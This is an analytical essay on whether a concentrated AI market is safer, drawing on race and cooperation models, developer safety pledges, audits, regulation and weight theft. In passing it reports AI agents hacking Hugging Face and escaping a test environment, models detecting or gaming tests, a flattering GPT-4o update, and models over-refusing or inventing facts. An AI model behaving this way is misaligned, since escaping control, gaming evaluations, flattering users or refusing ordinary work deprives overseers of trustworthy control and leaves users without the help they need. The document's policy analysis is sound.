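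Similar technologies generally make this problem worse too, but it only hurts the firms' profits. If the possible damage is very large and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when the firms wait for each other and none releases early.

As the risk rises in the model, firms stop releasing prematurely and wait instead. At still higher risks, no firm releases early, with or without competition. Competition is therefore most dangerous when a technology looks fairly safe but might not be. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology before it does more harm, which may not be true of an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The firms in the model also choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety.

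### Would a dominant developer spend its profits on safety?

A developer with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken, as in the original race model, but it may not choose to. Askell and colleagues think that a company able to keep out all future rivals would probably have weaker market incentives to invest in safety, though it would still have some.

Liability could give a company a reason to be careful, as in Choi and colleagues' model, as long as the damage isn't more than the company could ever pay. Its owners and staff could also push it to be careful. Askell and colleagues argue that motives other than profit nearly always favor care, and a company whose survival isn't at risk has more room to act on them.

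OpenAI is an uncertain case. A nonprofit foundation controls the company and has a duty to benefit humanity. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine have to look after both the foundation's mission and the company's investors.

Regulation worked fastest in 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its June release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government asked it to. Both interventions concerned what the models could do, and the government could have made them regardless of how many rivals each company had.

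### What developers did under pressure

Anthropic says it weakened a safety promise because of competition. Its original safety policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for every frontier developer, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

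The two lists can differ widely. For example, one threshold covers AI that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that even the most capable governments couldn't steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. It promises to meet the stricter standards if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too.

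Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, and the race models support it. But Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, and a monopolist might also drop a promise that became hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi gave the company credit for abandoning its commitments openly. A critic in a forum discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was angrier because Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. If promises last only until they become hard to keep, customers and rivals can't rely on them.

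Other developers have done much the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it announces the change and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the AI Safety Index, said in Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) that Google DeepMind and Meta had entirely dropped their pledges to pause alone. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that people inside the companies feel trapped because rivals would take their business if they stopped.

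Some companies have also shortened testing or delayed disclosure. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety document until weeks later.

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warn that competition can leave testers short of resources or stop companies from acting on what they find. They also model how weaker tests reduce the chance of noticing that a system has passed a danger threshold. In the simplest case, that chance is 1 − e^(−rx), where r is the sensitivity of the tests and x is how far past the threshold the system has gone. With r = 2, testers notice a system half a unit past the threshold 63 percent of the time. If r falls to 1, they notice it 39 percent of the time, and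 the system has to go twice as far past the threshold before the chance is back to 63 percent. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are in a test, which also makes testing harder.

There is also evidence of greater care. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several also added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so customers may have had little influence on the frameworks.

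One good practice, safety testing by another frontier developer, would be impossible under a monopoly. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models.

Public failures can also bring change, but their influence is easy to overstate. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, after OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face in July. However, *OpenAI Report Card* notes that an agreement with California's attorney general already required the foundation to add a director by late October.

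Customers sometimes punish developers for being careful. Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract.

### Comparing developers' safety

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its ratings will put pressure on companies' reputations and so offset the pressure to compete. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators:

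| Company | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | n/a |

Of the eight companies graded before, four received lower grades and only Meta's grade rose. If developers were competing on safety, more of them should be catching up. The best grade for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control, was a D+.

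The three frontier developers have the three best grades. That could mean a more concentrated market is safer, since the companies further behind appear less careful. It could also mean rich companies can afford larger safety teams. Tegmark raised that possibility and noted that all three are American, but declined to speculate.

The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the four lowest-rated companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey. It also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the ratings penalize open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. A good grade also doesn't guarantee strong defenses. Google DeepMind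 came third, yet its model was one of the two that FAR.AI broke for under $300.

Buyers are getting more information of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on December 1, partly to help users choose a model. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Most customers will notice when a model refuses a harmless request, but they have less reason to care whether it would help a stranger commit a crime.

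### Do buyers punish guessing?

Competition ought to work well at pushing developers to reduce guessing, where a model makes up a fact instead of answering "I don't know", because the person harmed is usually the one who relied on the answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In OpenAI's test of factual questions without web access, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often but made more things up. OpenAI also observed that so many refusals made the Claude models less useful.

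Buyers don't seem to have punished OpenAI for this. ChatGPT was still the most widely used chatbot in September 2026. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, but much of its growth came from coding, and both companies had replaced the tested models by then. Sales figures can't separate the effect of a model's honesty about what it doesn't know from the effects of the other things customers want.

Users may also like a fault until someone points it out. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people excessively. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off, but it went ahead, partly because users in a trial had liked the update. After the full release, users complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It then said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

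## Can a few developers agree to slow down?

Rival developers that push each other to hurry could instead agree to slow down. Companies that try to fix prices face a similar problem. They would all earn more by keeping prices high, but each could earn even more by undercutting the rest. A standard result in economics is that such agreements hold more easily among a few companies than among many.

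### The textbook condition

Suppose n equal developers agree to go slowly and split a profit of 1 in every period, so each earns 1/n. A developer that cheats by speeding up takes the whole profit for one period. Its rivals then notice and race forever after, and from then on competition leaves nobody any profit. The discount factor δ is what a developer thinks a profit of 1 in the next period is worth now. Keeping to the agreement is worth

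(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1/n)/(1 − δ)

Cheating is worth 1. Keeping to the agreement is therefore at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain an agreement to slow down, two developers need a discount factor of at least 0.50, three need 0.67 and five need 0.80. A developer in a larger group has more reason to cheat because its share of the agreed profit is smaller, but it could still take the whole market by cheating. Racing is also stable because no developer gains by slowing down alone, so a small group can cooperate but won't necessarily do so.

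These thresholds are easy to meet. If rivals notice cheating within a month and discount the future at 0.25 percent a month, the rate in Gan's model, the agreement could hold among about 400 developers. If cheating stays hidden for a year, the limit falls to 33. On this reasoning, either three or nine developers could cooperate.

The number of developers matters much more if cheating can end the game. Rivals can punish a cheater only if they are still able to compete with it, and a developer that pulls far enough ahead may never face competition again. Suppose a cheater has a probability q of winning the whole market permanently before anyone responds. The condition becomes

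δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n

Even a perfectly patient developer (δ = 1) will now cheat if q, its chance of taking everything by cheating, is greater than 1/n, the share it is certain to get by keeping the agreement. An agreement can therefore survive until q reaches 50 percent with two developers, 33 percent with three, and 11 percent with nine.

### When winning is dangerous too

That calculation leaves out the danger to the cheater. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher argues that this danger can make an agreement hold without any punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Many people describe the AI race this way, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would probably be very unstable because breaking out would be too easy.

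Say that winning the race is worth W, losing it costs W, and a loss of control costs both sides D. If the winner loses control with probability p, a side that builds powerful AI while the other holds back can expect

(1 − p)W − pD

This is negative if p is greater than W/(W + D), in which case each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The threshold is 10 percent if a loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so an agreement could make sense to them even if they expected no punishment for breaking it.

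But a side that expects the other to build still prefers to build, because it might win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. Both would rather hunt the stag, but neither wants to wait for it alone. The hard part is then for each side to be sure that the other won't build.

The threshold also depends on whose interests count. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes powerful AI will save them from aging and death may value winning far more than the public does.

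### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model what it takes for two firms to trust each other to stop developing a risky technology. The further the leading firm pushes the technology, the higher the risk of a disaster that wipes out both. Each firm chooses when to stop and cannot restart. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but it earns less if its rival continues. The risk ends only when both have stopped.

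If two firms can each immediately see the other stop, both will stop once the risk is high enough. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent. If that month carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds 2 percent, it would rather stop, as long as its rival does too. It can count on that, because the rival will see it stop and face much the same choice. The firms may still go further than a monopolist would, because part of each firm's gain from development comes at the other's expense.

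Fudenberg and Koh note that this argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops can expect the others to see it and follow. So if all developers could see what the others were doing, an agreement wouldn't require a small group. Having few developers would help mainly by making it easier for them to monitor each other.

However, a firm may not learn right away that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger the other is creating. If the delay is long enough, both firms may keep racing forever because neither gains by stopping first, and disaster is then certain eventually. If the delay is short, both firms stop, but somewhat late, because each wants the other to stop first.

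Distrust can do more damage. In another version of the model, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that will never stop racing. If both firms think this is likely enough, they race forever, even if both would have been willing to stop.

When firms distrust each other, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can help or hurt. If they agree to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster detection makes that wait less dangerous, which weakens the agreement. But it also makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will learn of the stop sooner and follow.

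The paper's numerical example shows both effects. If one period is a year, the example has a discount rate of 10 percent and a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. With no distrust, racing forever can sustain itself only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average. If each firm instead sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop, the outcomes are:

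| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Willing firms stop together at once, or both race forever |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Willing firms have at least some chance of stopping |

Cutting the delay from three years to one therefore makes things worse, although cutting it to a month makes them better. Even at a month, the paper's formula puts an upper limit of 38 percent on the chance that two willing firms will race forever. The exact figures matter little because the assumed danger is extreme, but they suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse.

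The model also makes verification easier than it would be in reality. Its firms can't restart, so a firm that has seen its rival stop never has to check again. A real developer could resume training in secret, and most of the 2026 proposals were for slowing down, which is harder to verify than stopping.

### What developers did in 2026

At Davos in January, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he was open to a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In July, staff at frontier laboratories published an open letter about pacing frontier development. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

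Amodei then called for a general slowdown on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that others can verify its promises.
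- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and the replies came the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers. Hassabis also agreed publicly, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

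Four leaders could endorse the idea within a day partly because there were so few of them. Endorsing it is much easier than agreeing on how fast each company may go and what happens if one goes faster. Even discussing those terms carried legal risk. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. Within a week, subscribers had sued all four companies over the alleged agreement. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

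In late September, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported. Three days later, on September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman did not sign for OpenAI, but its president, Greg Brockman, did. The other signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

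1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that fixes happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of penalties and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the reported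 terms limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

The accord might still make a later slowdown easier, because outside auditors could confirm that a company was keeping its word. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and a rival that never sees their findings has no more reason to trust the company than before. The companies could choose to share these findings at their regular meetings, if antitrust law allowed it.

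Anthropic has since gone further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, Amodei said the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had forced the delay.

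Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a head start is worth what Gan assumes, a six-week delay would lower a developer's chance of beating one equal rival from 50 to about 47 percent. Gan also found that most of the danger can remain when only one developer holds back.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Parekh pointed out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait is consistent with the company's statement in February that it could not commit to its strictest recommendations alone. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though the essay may not have been the reason.

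In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's wider strategy, which is for Anthropic to lead so that others copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. But when Anthropic and OpenAI actually slowed down, each company made the decision alone, about its own models. The promise of evaluators is the closest the rivals have come to a shared commitment on pace.

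### Developers outside the agreement

No Chinese company signed the accord, and followers could catch up if the leaders alone slowed down. If the followers are L months behind and maintain their speed while the leaders drop to a fraction s of theirs, the followers catch up after L/(1 − s) months. With a four-month gap, this takes eight months if the leaders go at half speed and 40 months if they go at 90 percent.

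In both cases, the leaders have given up four months of progress by the time the followers catch them. Leaders acting alone can therefore delay the frontier only by as much as their lead, however they spread out the slowdown. Estimates put open-weight models about three to ten months behind the frontier. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

The real limit may be looser, because some followers train on the leaders' outputs or copy their methods and would probably slow down too if there were less to copy. Nobody knows how much they would slow. The United States could also lengthen the lag by restricting chip sales to China, which Anthropic's policy chief called for on the day of the first essay. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

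Amodei nevertheless rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. The stag-hunt argument applies to governments as well as companies. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, and the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each country could use it to warn the other about an accident, but not to find out how fast the other was training its models.

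New entrants would become a bigger problem the longer a slowdown lasted. If the frontier stood still for two years, a model that cost $10 billion to train at the start would cost about $1.25 billion at the end, even if computing became no cheaper. This assumes that training costs halve about every eight months, the rate Goldstein and Salib cite. Many more companies could afford that lower cost. A slowdown that kept prices high would also give them more reason to enter, and researchers who disliked the slower pace could leave to join them. A private agreement among today's leaders wouldn't bind these newcomers, though a common rule in American law could bind those in the United States.

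## Are a few developers easier to oversee?

A common rule needs inspectors to enforce it, and they would have less work with three developers than with thirty. But a few large companies can organize more easily against inspectors, who would also have fewer companies to compare.

### What inspection costs

In the fall of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. At roughly 27 weeks of one person's work per developer, repeating the study would take one person about a year and a half for three developers and about 16 years for thirty.

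A shortage of qualified people is a better reason to want few developers than the expense of oversight, since sixteen salaries are trivial next to the companies' revenue. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) puts expertise first among the things evaluators need, including knowledge of how tests can mislead. If a country had 20 such specialists, it could assign six or seven to each of three developers, but less than one to each of thirty. The shortage should ease as more people learn the job.

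A market with fewer developers doesn't always have fewer sites to inspect. One company can train models in several data centers, and rivals can share a data center, as Anthropic and xAI do.

Having few developers also makes more demanding rules practical. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would need permission before any very large training run. It would have to tell the regulator what it planned to build, how capable it expected the model to be and how it would keep the model secure. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would check the results before allowing the release. The paper cites the small number of models to regulate as an advantage of this system.

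Such a regulator would have a lot to read. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its argument about misalignment, where models act against their makers' intentions, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that testers have missed. If each developer produced two reports of this length a year, the total would be about 1,100 pages for three developers and 3,300 for nine.

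### How many companies the laws reach

Current laws identify the most important developers mainly by how much computing they use for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its top tier, for models with "systemic risk", if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶. Both state laws apply their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

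| Law | Main threshold | Developers reached (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, top tier | 10²⁵ operations | A dozen or more |
| California SB 53, large developers | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Five to eight |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Five to eight |

The state laws don't name companies, but they almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba have enough revenue and would be covered if they have trained a large enough model. The EU has broader rules for general-purpose models, which cover many more companies. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received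 them, though the European Commission did not publish the full list.

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. It also misses more capable models, because developers learn to train them with less compute. By a standard estimate, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, while the weaker GPT-4 was over it. The Commission can add a model like V3 to the top tier, but if it does this often, the tier will no longer be small.

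### Capture

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are better at getting their way. Suppose a safety rule would cost AI developers $900 million in total, and a lobbying campaign costing $120 million would defeat it. With three equal developers, each would save $300 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With nine, each would save only $100 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would hope the others paid. The public is a far larger group, and if the rule were worth $10 to each person, hardly anyone would campaign for it.

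George Stigler, another economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. Large developers can afford to write a 186-page safety argument, but a startup may not be able to. A rule that is practical only because there are few developers could therefore help keep the number small. Korinek and Vipra warned of growing regulatory capture and of established developers lobbying to deter new ones.

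AI companies and their backers have spent heavily on politics, but not all on the same side. In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes state-by-state AI regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million, though not all of it on AI.

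Olson's argument depends on the companies wanting the same thing, and they evidently disagree about state regulation. If there had been only one developer, supporters of regulation would have had no rich ally in the industry. But rivals that disagree about state laws could still agree on rules that shut out newcomers.

A government may also hesitate to stop a company it depends on. If it shuts down one of three equal suppliers, it loses a third of its supply until the others can fill the gap, compared with a tenth if it has ten suppliers. The US government has not hesitated much so far. It suspended Fable 5 in June, and the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use, but both times the government could turn to OpenAI or Google.

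### Judging each developer by the others

A company usually knows much better than its regulator what it could achieve if it tried. The economist Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) proposes a way around this for local monopolies, such as power companies that each serve a different region. The regulator sets each company's price according to the average costs of similar companies. A company then can't charge customers for its own waste, but it keeps what it saves by being efficient.

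The same idea could work for safety. Suppose a regulator tests how often three developers' models help with dangerous requests, and gets 8 percent for developer A, 3 percent for B and 2 percent for C. A insists that nobody could do better than 8 percent, which would be hard to dispute if A were the only developer. But the regulator can require A to match the 2.5 percent average of B and C. A gains nothing by holding back, because its own result doesn't affect its target. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard similarly includes only defenses that some developer already has.

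Each extra developer makes the comparison more reliable, but by less than the one before. Suppose luck and legitimate differences between products typically shift each result by 2 points. With n developers, the average of the other developers' results is typically off by 2/√(n − 1) points. That is 2 points with two developers, 1 with five and 0.7 with nine. A regulator would lose little reliability if nine developers became five, but would have no comparison if two became one.

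Comparing companies with one another doesn't work if they agree to do equally badly, which is easier for a small group. It also can't reveal a weakness they all share. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's ratings, so matching the average in that category would achieve very little.

METR has begun to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed together the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could go rogue. Comparison also made METR's later study of Anthropic harder to interpret. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores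 may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are probably the closest outsiders have come to inspecting a frontier developer, and the terms have changed several times. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions METR thought too coarse.

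Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and had less confidence in the company's safeguards.

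In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it kept the right to redact sensitive information.

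METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

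The access still revealed things the public would not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

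Anthropic said it redacted the report to avoid speeding up other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, the company refused to hand over the full version. White (2026) conceded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this secrecy "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A monopolist would have less reason to keep such secrets, though it could still worry about thieves and foreign governments. With several rivals, a regulator would need to see the evidence in confidence, and the public would need to trust the regulator enough to accept its verdict.

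### Powers, staff and independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. AI companies give METR access and let it use their models for free. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

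METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence against outright capture. But METR can only publish its findings. It can't order changes as a bank supervisor can, and having fewer developers to oversee would not give it that authority.

Some governments have had to rely on companies' goodwill too. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government's AI institute test major models before release, but the agreements were voluntary, like the later White House Accord.

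The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's October revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation, equal to seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

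Even the EU's powers may not reach the models that most need inspection. 虎嗅网 points out that the AI Act's definition leaves out models that companies use only for research and development before putting them on the market. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

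An inspector with full legal powers would also need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish their evidence so that outside researchers can help work out the standards. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's practice of showing evidence to a few evaluators and redacting much of it for everyone else.

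## Are a few developers easier to protect from theft?

Inspectors can oversee a model only while its developer controls it. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model on their own computers, out of sight of any regulator. With fewer developers, thieves have fewer targets, but each may hold more worth stealing.

### What thieves want

Weights are the main target because they hold the result of everything a developer spent on training. A thief with enough chips could use them immediately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on, and that theft by a rival country could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That estimate looks too high for a model already on sale, since open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly three to ten months. An unreleased model would be worth more to a thief.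 Anthropic's August risk report disclosed one called Model 2, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its theft would be "extremely bad".

Training methods are harder to protect than weights. Developers can keep weights on secured servers, but methods are also in code, documents, conversations and employees' heads, as the research institute RAND points out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte per second, for instance, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy. Such a limit doesn't protect a method that an employee could explain in conversation. Woollacott reports in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages that year and stole details of its technology.

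How much protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

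The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

### Counting the targets

Suppose n developers have comparable models and each has a chance p of losing its weights over some period. Developers that publish their weights don't count, since anyone can download those. If the chances are independent and one theft is enough to do the damage, the total risk is

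1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 10 percent with one developer, 27 percent with three, 41 percent with five and 61 percent with nine.

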